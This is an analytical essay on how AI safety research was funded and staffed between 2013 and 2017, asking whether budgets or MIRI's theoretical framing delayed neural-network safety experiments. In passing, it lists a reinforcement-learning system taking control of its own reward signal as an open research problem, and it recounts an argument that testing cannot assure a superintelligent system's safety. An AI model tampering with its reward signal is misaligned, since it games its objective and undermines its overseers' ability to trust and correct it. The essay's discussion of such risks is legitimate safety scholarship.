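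Amodei and colleagues distinguished their approach from that of the institutes, describing MIRI's research as more philosophical and saying it had not focused much on modern machine learning. They preferred practical problems that researchers could test on existing systems, and thought talk of superintelligence could make the discussion needlessly speculative.

Amodei and Christiano advised Open Philanthropy on its grants, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* thanks three Open Philanthropy staff, Daniel Dewey, Nick Beckstead and Holden Karnofsky, for helpful discussions. It also thanks Jessica Taylor of MIRI and Ord. The list has 20 names, many of them from Google and OpenAI, so being on it is weak evidence of influence. Open Philanthropy's interest may have encouraged the authors, but Google Brain had already given them time to write the paper and encouraged them to publish it.

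There is less evidence that workshops and conferences started projects. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* cites the 2015 open letter and the list of research priorities from FLI's Puerto Rico conference, but only as other calls for work on safety. According to the paper, informal essays by Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt inspired parts of its agenda. FLI paid for Steinhardt's 2016 workshop on reliable machine learning, which may have introduced people to each other, but none of the acknowledgements credits a workshop with starting a project.

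Funding at Stanford mattered partly because it trained researchers. Steinhardt, a doctoral student there, had fellowships from the Hertz Foundation, a private charity, and the National Science Foundation. Neither was specifically for AI safety, so he was fairly free to choose his subject. Open Philanthropy's grant to Liang supported about three graduate students, so it could have a lasting effect even if the certificates would have appeared without it. The students learned to do this kind of research from someone who took catastrophic risks seriously, and some of them would later have students of their own.

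## Was the field short of money or of people who could use it?

In 2016 Stuart Russell thought his planned centre at Berkeley could spend up to $2 million in its first year, and Open Philanthropy gave it $1.1 million a year. That year OpenAI, whose backers had pledged $1 billion, had perhaps one and a half people working on safety. Informed people could therefore disagree about whether the field lacked money or researchers, depending on which part they looked at.

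### The argument over talent gaps

80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good with their careers, argued in *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015) that researchers were scarcer than money. It defined a cause as having a talent gap if adding a paid worker with the right skills would produce much more progress than adding money equal to their salary.

Suppose a laboratory pays its researchers $100,000 a year and has a vacancy that nobody suitable has applied for. One more good researcher would let it finish two extra studies a year, while another $100,000 would pay for some equipment and perhaps a quarter of a study. The laboratory has a talent gap, which a donor can do little to close quickly.

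80,000 Hours thought AI safety was more short of qualified people than of money. FHI and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge had recently raised large academic grants for safety research, but 80,000 Hours doubted that the organisations could fill all the posts with talented people. It also knew of other major funders, including billionaires, who wanted to pay safety researchers but thought there were too few good ones. It argued that raising salaries would not help much, because the skills took many years to acquire and few people were interested.

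80,000 Hours expected the imbalance between money and people to grow. Open Philanthropy was giving away several tens of millions of dollars a year across all its causes, but might eventually have $8 billion to give. 80,000 Hours estimated that Open Philanthropy would need to spend well over $400 million a year to use this up. The number of people doing the work was not about to grow by a comparable amount.

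Much of this evidence is second-hand. 80,000 Hours did not say how many posts were vacant, and an organisation that gives career advice has some interest in concluding that careers matter more than donations. It also mentioned other funders who held back because they doubted that anybody could make progress on the problem. They wanted to see results first, but producing those results required funding.

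Karnofsky was more optimistic about what money could do in his 2016 account of the opportunity for Open Philanthropy. He believed that some existing organisations could use substantially more money well, and that the field was doing far less work than it productively could. That same year, MIRI told its donors that it was short of money, although it had enough to cover more than a year's expenses. In 2017 Dewey added that few other funders had entered the field since Karnofsky's post, although advanced AI was attracting more attention.

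The disagreement is largely about which skills the work needed. 80,000 Hours assumed that a safety researcher takes many years to train. Dewey thought that AI departments already had people with the right skills, so a funder could get PhD students started on safety problems fairly soon. Dewey was probably closer to the truth about neural-network experiments, because the main experiments of 2017 used standard reinforcement learning methods. 80,000 Hours had the better argument about MIRI's mathematics, which required an unusual kind of researcher.

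In 2018, 80,000 Hours partly conceded the point, saying that its talk of talent gaps had caused confusion and that problem areas lack specific skills. It had already published a post on why organisations that put a high financial value on their latest hire were not hiring faster.

*What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017), 80,000 Hours' survey of organisations, is not much help with neural networks. Of the 36 respondents it lists, seven came from AI Impacts, the Cambridge centre, FHI or MIRI, and five from Open Philanthropy. It lists nobody under Russell's centre, DeepMind or OpenAI, though some of the six people in its "other" category may have worked at one of these.

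### Nearly 300 applications for 37 grants

The Future of Life Institute's 2015 round gives a rough measure of how much money researchers wanted.

| | Applied for | Awarded | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | nearly 300 | 37 | 12% |
| Money | $105 million | $6.7 million | 6% |
| Average per team | about $350,000 | about $181,000 | 52% |

Applicants asked FLI for almost 16 times as much as they got, but that ratio probably overstates the shortage of money. A first-round application takes little effort, and some applicants were probably offering to relabel work they were already doing. With Open Philanthropy's help, FLI also funded all the proposals that its reviewers considered the strongest.

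How much good work went unfunded depends on how strict the reviewers were. The requests that FLI did not meet came to about $98 million. If 1% of that money would have paid for worthwhile research, the field was short of about $1 million, or roughly $0.3 million a year over three years. At 10%, the shortage was $3.3 million a year, half of what the whole field spent in 2016. The rejected proposals are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell which estimate is closer. Neither estimate includes the strong applicants who withdrew between the two stages.

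Success rates are also hard to interpret without knowing what limited the number of awards. Later rounds illustrate this because much more money was available by then.

| Round | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2015 | 12% |
| Long-Term Future Fund, a round in 2021 | 19% |
| Long-Term Future Fund, another round in 2021 | 54% |
| SERI MATS, summer 2023 | 13% |

The Long-Term Future Fund makes mostly small grants, many of them to individuals. Its applicants' success rate nearly tripled between two rounds in the same year, so the rate can vary widely even for a single funder.

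SERI MATS is a training programme where experienced researchers supervise newcomers to AI safety. In summer 2023 it accepted about 60 of its 460 applicants, almost the same proportion as FLI had funded eight years earlier. The programme cost less than $1 million, while Open Philanthropy alone spent about $46 million on AI safety that year, so a shortage of people able to supervise the other 400 is a more likely reason for their rejection than a lack of money.

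The comparison with 2015 is imperfect because FLI was choosing research projects, mostly led by established academics, while SERI MATS was choosing trainees, who need much more of other people's time than professors with grants do. A success rate of 12% or 13% could result from either kind of shortage. It isn't unusually low for science, since the US National Science Foundation's graduate fellowship programme accepts about 16% of applicants.

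### What Russell could have spent

Russell's centre is better evidence that money was short, because everything else was ready. Open Philanthropy knew of no other mainstream academic as senior as Russell who was as focused on reducing the risks of advanced AI. He had seven professors willing to join him, but would not announce the centre without substantial new money.

Russell already had about $340,000 from FLI, $280,000 from DARPA and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research. He had committed most of this money or was about to. He had also applied to the National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million over ten years, but competition was strong and the decision was months away. Open Philanthropy knew of nobody else who might soon give the centre a large sum.

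The next table compares Russell's estimates with what the centre later received and spent. The spending figures come from an annual review of AI safety organisations for donors, and the figure for the 2021 grant comes from Open Philanthropy.

| | $ million a year | Share of Russell's $7 million |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's 2016 grant | 1.11 | 16% |
| Russell's estimate for the first year | 1.5 to 2.0 | 21% to 29% |
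| Spending in 2018 | 1.45 | 21% |
| Spending in 2019 | 2.00 | 29% |
| Planned spending in 2020 | 2.15 | 31% |
| Open Philanthropy's 2021 grant | 2.39 | 34% |
| Russell's estimate for later years, if fully funded | about 7 | 100% |

The centre took until 2018 or 2019 to spend what Russell had thought it could spend in its first year. Professors asking for money tend to be optimistic about how fast they can spend it, and the first grant covered only 56% to 74% of his first-year estimate. The low spending could therefore have come from too little money, too few people or both.

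The first appointments suggest that hiring was slow. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*, Rosie Campbell left the BBC to become the centre's assistant director in October 2017, 14 months after the award. In March 2018, MIRI's newsletter reported that Andrew Critch had become the centre's first research scientist. Critch was on leave from MIRI, one of the field's two original institutes, and had been helping to launch the centre. A shortage of experienced people would explain his appointment, although the centre may also have preferred somebody it knew.

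By late 2018 the centre had enough money for about two years of expenses, including grants that funders had promised but not yet paid. It budgeted around $3 million for 2019 and spent about $2 million. Since it had money available, it was probably short of people. However, some of the promised money was for later years, so the centre could not have spent all of it at once.

### Did the forecast come true?

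In 2016, Open Philanthropy estimated a 50% chance that within two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and would have a reasonably good reputation with at least one technical adviser.

The centre probably missed the spending condition by about a year. It spent $1.45 million in 2018 and reached $2 million in 2019. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a separate non-profit, also paid for work on the centre's behalf. Counting all of a $403,890 grant that BERI received in July 2017 would bring the 2018 figure to $1.85 million. Adding all of a further $250,000 grant to BERI would take it past $2 million, but BERI is very unlikely to have spent both grants entirely on the centre within 12 months.

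The centre probably met the condition on reputation. Founders Pledge's *Center for Human-Compatible AI* cites Dewey for some evidence that the centre was helping the technical field grow, and notes that a major machine-learning conference had accepted three of the centre's papers. But both conditions had to hold, so the forecast most likely still failed. One missed forecast at 50% confidence is no sign of bad judgement. An official score would also need some care, because people at Open Philanthropy usually score their own predictions.

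The miss is weak evidence of a shortage of people, because the centre also had to raise almost half of the $2 million from other funders.

Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* (2017) describes a further obstacle, which is that universities often find it difficult to spend money flexibly on technical and administrative help. BERI could hire contractors and part-time staff for Russell's centre, and had already done so for web development and events. Open Philanthropy gave BERI $250,000 for machine-learning engineers after professors and students persuaded it that the centre would make more progress with more engineering support.

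If BERI could hire engineers for a centre as soon as somebody gave it the money, the centre had been short of money it could spend freely rather than of people. This is one reason to doubt 80,000 Hours' argument that higher pay would have made little difference. There were already engineers with machine learning experience in 2017, and they did not need years of training in AI safety to be useful to somebody who had that training.

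### Few professors, and little of their time

Open Philanthropy's grants to its first four university groups involved 13 named professors. Not all of them worked mainly on machine learning; Tom Griffiths, one of Russell's colleagues, was a psychologist. Thirteen is very few for machine learning, whose largest conferences accepted hundreds of papers a year.

Most of these professors had other research to do. Percy Liang, Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan each planned to spend a fifth of their time on AI safety, together the equivalent of three fifths of one professor's time. The Montreal group had already received as much money as its professors said they could use productively, so more would have bought little extra work from them in 2017.

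Karnofsky had noticed the same problem a year earlier. Leading researchers were so busy that it was hard even to get thorough advice from them. About three quarters of the 25 researchers he and his colleagues had spoken to were tenure-track academics or senior staff at companies. Most of the 25 were generally supportive but seemed not to have spent much time thinking about the risks. He also thought that the fields of AI and machine learning gave researchers little incentive to take up the subject. Grants can improve that incentive somewhat by paying for students and making the subject more respectable, but they don't give professors more time.

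Google and OpenAI could have paid for far more safety researchers than the five or so full-time equivalents they had in 2016, so a lack of money did not keep those teams small. They may have struggled to find suitable people, or they may have preferred to spend on making AI more capable. If they did not want more safety researchers, the size of their teams is weak evidence of how many were available.

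Whether a project could find people depended partly on what it could pay. An average FLI project had around $60,000 a year, while a safety researcher at a company cost roughly $300,000. A university that offered a student's stipend and found no experienced applicants was short of people willing to work for that pay. With five times as much money, it might have hired someone from a company, but the field would have gained a researcher only if the company replaced the one it lost.

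### Money first, people later

A field can be short of both money for training and trained people. Suppose ten professors are willing to work on safety, and each could supervise two more doctoral students at $100,000 a year per student. The professors will say the field lacks money, because they have 20 unfunded places. Filling those places would take only $2 million a year, so a donor who offers $5 million a year will find nobody to spend the last $3 million and will conclude that the field lacks talent.

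Now suppose the donor pays for the 20 places for five years, and half of the graduates stay in the field, where each can use $300,000 a year.

| Hypothetical field | Year 1 | Year 6, if the donor paid for students | Year 6, if nobody did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professors | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Trained researchers | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Money the field can use each year | $2 million | $5 million | $2 million |

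The field can use the full $5 million in the sixth year only because someone first spent $10 million on training. If donors had instead waited for the talent gap to close by itself, it would still be open.

Russell's centre grew in roughly this way. According to Founders Pledge, it went from a small group of professors and students to about 25 PhD students and a staff of five, and in the 2020–21 academic year it was funding and training 25 to 30 PhD students. Former members took jobs at Stanford, Princeton, MIT and DeepMind. Founders Pledge is not a neutral source, because it was recommending the centre to donors and had received unrelated grants from Open Philanthropy. Many of the students would have studied AI at Berkeley anyway, but the centre may have changed what they worked on, which would also increase the number of safety researchers.

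Researchers can also attract money. 80,000 Hours wrote in 2015 that earlier demonstrations of progress had brought large increases in funding, and Karnofsky became more willing to fund the subject after conversations about open technical problems. A few researchers with little funding could therefore help persuade a donor, whose money then paid to train more people.

The balance between money and people kept changing after 2018. In 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?*, Benjamin Todd recalls wondering whether the number of people was starting to catch up with the money, because no new donor on the scale of Good Ventures had appeared. Large gains on donors' investments then shifted the balance again. Todd was writing about effective altruism as a whole, so the balance in AI safety may have changed somewhat differently.

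By 2026 a single organisation could use far more money than Russell had ever asked for. The grant that Coefficient Giving's staff recommended for Redwood Research comes to about $35 million a year, five times his estimate for a fully funded centre. Prices have risen since 2016, and laboratories now probably spend a larger share of their budgets on computing, so staff numbers have grown less than funding. But a donor who had offered $35 million a year to an independent safety laboratory in 2016 would have struggled to find one that could spend it.

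## Does the timing show that budgets, rather than framing, held the work back?

The timing alone cannot show this, because too much else changed between 2014 and 2017. The argument from timing runs as follows:

1. Before 2015, AI safety researchers had little money and ran almost no experiments on neural networks.
2. From 2015, donors and companies put in much more money.
3. Experiments on neural networks followed within about two years.
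4. So a shortage of money had been holding the experiments back.

The first three statements are roughly true, but the conclusion follows only if nothing else that could have led to the experiments changed in the same years.

### Little money and few experiments

The two original institutes spent only $1.75 million in 2014, and the 2016 literature list contains no clear experiment. But MIRI had little money partly because some potential donors disagreed with it. MIRI (2014) published an email conversation in which a summary of Holden Karnofsky's exchanges with MIRI's supporters begins with him finding the case weak. If MIRI's view of the problem put off donors and steered its staff away from neural networks, that view would help explain both the small budget and the missing experiments.

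On 27 October 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI met Karnofsky, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei. The transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), records what MIRI wanted money for. Yudkowsky describes a plan to bring together people who could map out the theoretical problems, and then "find enough money to fund them".

MIRI's leaders had considered machine learning. Muehlhauser thought that a patchwork of machine-learning and other algorithms was probably the fastest route to human-level AI. But he compared a safe system to autopilot software, which engineers design differently from the start because they need guarantees about how it will behave. Yudkowsky was willing to use statistical learning as one component of a safe system, though he wasn't sure how much anyone could do with it.

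Yudkowsky also gave a reason to expect little from experiments, and a larger budget would not have answered it. After 1,000 independent draws from a barrel without a failure, he was willing to put the chance of failure on the next draw below 1 in 1,000. Using a system in the real world after testing it 10,000 times in simulation is different, because the real world is not another draw from the same barrel. A system far more intelligent than people would face conditions that no earlier test had covered, so he did not believe that statistical testing could give even 90% confidence in it.

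Steinhardt was less convinced that developers had to build in safety from the start, and he doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the work. Amodei doubted that using perceptual methods nobody could understand from the inside would necessarily make an AI dangerous. Both later helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The dispute over methods was under way 21 months before the Future of Life Institute (FLI) announced its grants. MIRI's leaders were talking to a possible funder, so they had a reason to make money sound useful, but little reason to exaggerate their preference for theory in front of people who doubted it.

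### Did the money come early enough?

The table assumes a delay of one to two years between the first money and a published paper.

| Source of money | Start | When papers should appear | Early experiments that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLI's research projects | September 2015 | September 2016 to September 2017 | Oxford study of human intervention, July 2017 |
| OpenAI's founding | December 2015 | December 2016 to December 2017 | Study of human preferences, June 2017 |
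| Open Philanthropy's grant for Stuart Russell's centre | August 2016 | August 2017 to August 2018 | Possibly some Berkeley papers from 2018 |
| DeepMind's larger safety team | End of 2016 | End of 2017 to end of 2018 | Gridworlds, November 2017, slightly early |
| Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI | March 2017 | March 2018 to March 2019 | Possibly some OpenAI papers from 2018 |
| Open Philanthropy's grants to Stanford and Montreal | July 2017 | July 2018 to July 2019 | Stanford's second paper on guarantees, November 2018 |

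The grants that began in mid-2017 cannot explain the first experiments. The study of human preferences came out a month before the Stanford and Montreal grants started, and the Stanford group released its first certificate within about four months of receiving its main grant.

FLI's round was early enough that it could have contributed to the Oxford study, which appeared 22 months after most of the projects were due to start, or about 18 months after the beginning of 2016 if recipients spent nothing before then. But only a small part of the $6.7 million FLI awarded was for neural networks, so the Oxford study, one of the main experiments of 2017, is modest support for the budget explanation.

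The dates fit well with the idea that company money made the experiments possible. However, OpenAI and DeepMind were never as short of money as MIRI had been, and they already employed people who trained neural networks for other purposes. Their experiments are therefore weak evidence of what a small theory institute would have done with a larger budget.

The hope of winning later grants probably doesn't explain the main experiments of 2017, since they came from two companies and an already funded Oxford team.

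The field also lacked people to lead this kind of research, even after spending had almost quadrupled. In a February 2017 post for AI Impacts, Sebastian Farquhar called for more work to develop lead researchers who could advance the *Concrete Problems* agenda.

### What else changed between 2014 and 2017

Five other changes could each have led to more experiments:

- Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014 and made the risks a public subject. David Krueger, then a deep-learning student in Montreal, writes in *Diary of a Doomer* that AI researchers engaged with the subject only because they felt they had to defend themselves.
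- Deep learning made visible progress. MIRI took the success of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, as a sign that existing methods ran into surprisingly few obstacles when developers scaled them up. Experiments on current networks therefore looked more relevant to future systems.
- OpenAI's founding in December 2015 gave people who cared about safety somewhere to work beside experts in neural networks.
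- Tools improved. The experiments of 2017 relied on learning algorithms from 2015 and 2016, and some used free software from OpenAI.
- Machine-learning researchers became more willing to discuss advanced AI. When Krueger told his labmates, probably in 2013 or 2014, that superhuman AI would "eat the earth", they looked at him as if he were crazy. By 2017 MIRI thought many researchers were more open to thinking about general intelligence than they had been a few years earlier.

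Some of these changes also brought in money. In September 2016, Karnofsky wrote in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that he had come to take the risks more seriously, partly because of the reception of *Superintelligence* and what he heard about FLI's Puerto Rico conference. The same events may have changed researchers' minds directly.

A shared cause could explain why the money came before the papers, even if the money had no effect. A donor who read *Superintelligence* in 2014 could make a grant within a year. A researcher who read it that year might need three years to learn new methods, run a study and publish it. The grant would arrive in 2015 and the paper in 2017, even though the grant had paid for none of the work.

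OpenAI's founding is particularly hard to classify because it brought money, skilled colleagues and a preference for neural networks all at once. People on either side can cite it as evidence.

### The new funder had its own view of the problem

Open Philanthropy, the largest new funder, had its own view of which research was promising. Karnofsky opened the 2013 meeting by saying that he, Amodei and Steinhardt often talked about how bad MIRI's strategy seemed. By 2016 Amodei and Steinhardt were among the advisers who helped Open Philanthropy assess MIRI's research.

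Many of the research problems Karnofsky listed in 2016 came from machine learning, though some were theoretical. One was how to stop a reinforcement-learning system from taking control of its own reward signal, and another was how to make learned systems easier to understand. He wrote that Open Philanthropy would not have joined FLI's round if non-technical staff had had to choose the grantees.

Relying on technical advisers was reasonable, but it meant that the field's budget and its dominant framing changed together. When Open Philanthropy paid a professor who already trained neural networks, it both added money and shifted the field toward people who liked experiments. If it had given the first $30 million it could spare to theorists, the money would have arrived at about the same time, but the research might have looked very different.

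Cases in which only the budget or only the framing changed would be more informative.

| | Researchers who preferred theory | Researchers willing to train neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Little safety money | MIRI before 2015, which did mathematics | Owain Evans's team at Oxford, which ran an experiment |
| Much more money | MIRI from 2017, which did mathematics and programming, mostly not on neural networks | OpenAI and DeepMind, which ran experiments |

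The argument from timing compares MIRI before 2015 with OpenAI and DeepMind in 2017, which differed from MIRI in both money and framing. MIRI's later years and the Oxford study are better tests, because mainly the budget changed in the first case and mainly the framing in the second. Both support the view that framing, rather than budgets, held the work back, but they are only two cases, and the Oxford team could hardly have done its work without money.

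### Would a change of mind have been enough?

Researchers with a new view of the problem still needed someone to pay them to work on it. Amodei and Steinhardt were already questioning MIRI's approach in 2013, but their own agenda appeared only in 2016, after Google Brain had given Amodei and his colleagues there time to write it. The 2017 experiments used little computing, but they took months of work by people who could have earned good money doing something else. Even if every researcher in the field had become interested in neural networks in 2012, there would probably have been few experiments without more funding.

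This is the best reply for the budget explanation, and the experiments did need money. But much of that money did not have to come from donors who cared about safety. Universities and companies were already paying people to train neural networks, and some of those people could have turned to safety without a special grant. Steinhardt, for example, had general fellowships. Krueger says the people he met in Montreal in 2013 mostly hadn't thought about the risks. If researchers with ordinary jobs had changed their minds about safety, they could have run some experiments even while safety budgets stayed small.

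Safety donors could still help by moving interested people into suitable jobs. Paul Christiano had an FLI grant at Berkeley before he joined OpenAI. At the time of the 2013 meeting, he was developing a mathematical theory of probability that had come out of a MIRI workshop. Four years later, he was the first author of the study of human preferences. If budgets had held the work back, we would expect a theorist like him to turn to experiments once he had the resources, but he may also have changed his mind about which questions to study.

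Supporters of the framing explanation can argue that the existing institutes might have spent the same money on work other than neural networks. MIRI would almost certainly have spent it on more theory. Yudkowsky said so in 2013, and even the machine-learning agenda that MIRI announced in 2016 consisted of eight theoretical problems. FHI is a less clear case because it helped pay for the Oxford experiment, but most of its later growth was in other subjects.

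This reply does more damage to the budget explanation, which is a claim about the early researchers themselves. It doesn't settle whether a donor could have got experiments done earlier by paying other people.

### What participants later said

Jessica Taylor led MIRI's machine-learning agenda, which had stalled by 2017. The main reason she gave that year, in *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda*, was that the problems were very difficult. She and her colleagues had chosen them mostly because they seemed important and plausibly solvable, without a strong sense of how to make progress. The problems also turned out to be poorly suited to pure theory, which she preferred to experiments, and she spent most of her time on other work she found more appealing, including logical induction.

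Taylor does not mention a lack of money when explaining her own slow progress. This is fairly good evidence that money did not hold her back, because a shortage of funds would have been a more comfortable excuse than her own preferences. She also dates her interest in machine learning to around March 2016, five months before Open Philanthropy's first grant to MIRI, so that grant cannot have prompted the new agenda unless she was already thinking about what a future funder might like.

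Karnofsky's 2016 account is useful mainly because it shows a funder changing his mind. He had suspected that AI experts had a good reason for ignoring the arguments about risk. One possible reason was the distinction between AI that gives people information, as a tool, and AI that pursues goals, as an agent. As he got to know the experts better, he concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise. He was explaining a major new priority to the public, so he had some interest in presenting his change of mind as a response to evidence, but he was also admitting to an earlier mistake.

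In January 2023, Christiano defended his work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He wrote that his reasons for doing it from 2017 to 2020 rested on views he had held in 2015. If he remembers correctly, he held those views before OpenAI hired him, so his framing probably didn't come from the job.

In the discussion below *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano doubted that nobody else would have developed RLHF. He thought John Schulman of OpenAI would have done this or something equally good. A critic replied that no other laboratory focused on AI's capabilities had set up its own version, except Anthropic, which employed many of the same people. The critic also thought Schulman was partly motivated by safety.

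Christiano had a personal stake in the argument. He eventually ran OpenAI's language-model alignment team, according to Filan (2021), and his critic blamed the method for much of ChatGPT's success and for the investment race that followed. Christiano bears less responsibility for any harm if other people would soon have done the same work. If he is right that they would have, safety money brought the method forward by a few years at most. His critic thought the method depended on a few people who cared about safety, which would make supporting them more important. But their argument was mostly about language models after 2020, so it is only indirect evidence about the first experiments.

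Krueger wrote *Diary of a Doomer* about 12 years after he arrived in Montreal. He recalls that Yoshua Bengio, one of his supervisors, blamed the worries about AI on people who "read too much science fiction". When Bengio sent the research group an article criticising FLI's open letter, Krueger objected, and 66 replies followed. Krueger presents himself as having been right before almost everyone else, which may affect how dismissive he remembers his colleagues being. But he reproduces his email from the time, so his account of the dispute doesn't rest on memory alone.

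Bengio's group accepted Open Philanthropy's money for safety research in 2017, so by then Bengio must have become more interested in the subject, or at least willing to let his students work on it. The debate within his laboratory may have contributed to that change as much as the grant did.

### What $1 million might have bought in 2013

A $1 million donation to a professor of deep learning in September 2013 would have exceeded what MIRI spent that year, but would not have been much more than the $0.83 million MIRI could spare at the end of December.

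The estimate below rests on four assumptions:

- The grant supports three doctoral students for three years at $100,000 a year each, which leaves $100,000 for computers.
- The students spend their first year learning to train networks.
- After that, each student finishes one paper every two years, because the free tools of 2017 do not exist yet.
- Only some of the papers are safety experiments, and the share depends on what the professor and students want to study.

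safety experiments = 3 students × productive years × ½ paper a year × share on safety

By the end of 2015, each student would have had one and a third productive years, so the students would have produced two papers in total. By the end of the grant in August 2016, they would have produced three.

| Hypothetical professor | Share on safety | Experiments by end of 2015 | Experiments by August 2016 |
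|---|---|---|---|
| Doubts the risks and mostly continues earlier research | 10% | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Has no strong view and lets the students choose | 40% | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Shares the donor's concern | 80% | 1.6 | 2.4 |

If output grows in proportion to money, a donor would have to give the doubtful professor $8 million to get as many safety experiments as the concerned one would produce with $1 million. The shares are guesses, and a smaller difference between the professors would make the budget matter more. But even in the best case, the donor would get only one or two experiments before 2016.

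The concerned professor would also have been hard to find. Krueger remembers deep learning in 2012 as a fringe topic with only a handful of research groups. When Krueger reached Montreal, Geoffrey Hinton had just left for Google and Yann LeCun was about to leave for Facebook. The second row is therefore more realistic than the third, and the first may be more realistic still.

An offer of money might have made safety work on neural networks more likely. A professor who doubted the risks could have used it to hire students like Krueger, who had entered the field because he was worried about extinction. But Krueger was still learning basic programming at the start of his master's degree, so he could not have produced results quickly. A professor might also have refused money for a subject that colleagues considered science fiction.

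Some early experiments would probably have led nowhere. Christiano said in 2023 that he had expected research on debate and on splitting up tasks to start working with a smaller version of GPT-3, and that he had been wrong by about two orders of magnitude. A student in 2014 could easily have made a similar mistake and chosen a question that the networks of the day were too weak to answer. Adversarial inputs were a safer topic, because researchers had just discovered that such inputs could fool existing networks.

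The grant's most valuable result might have been the three students. Google and OpenAI had the equivalent of about five full-time safety researchers in 2016, so three more with neural network experience would have increased that number by more than half. A successful early experiment might also have eased Karnofsky's doubts about tractability sooner.
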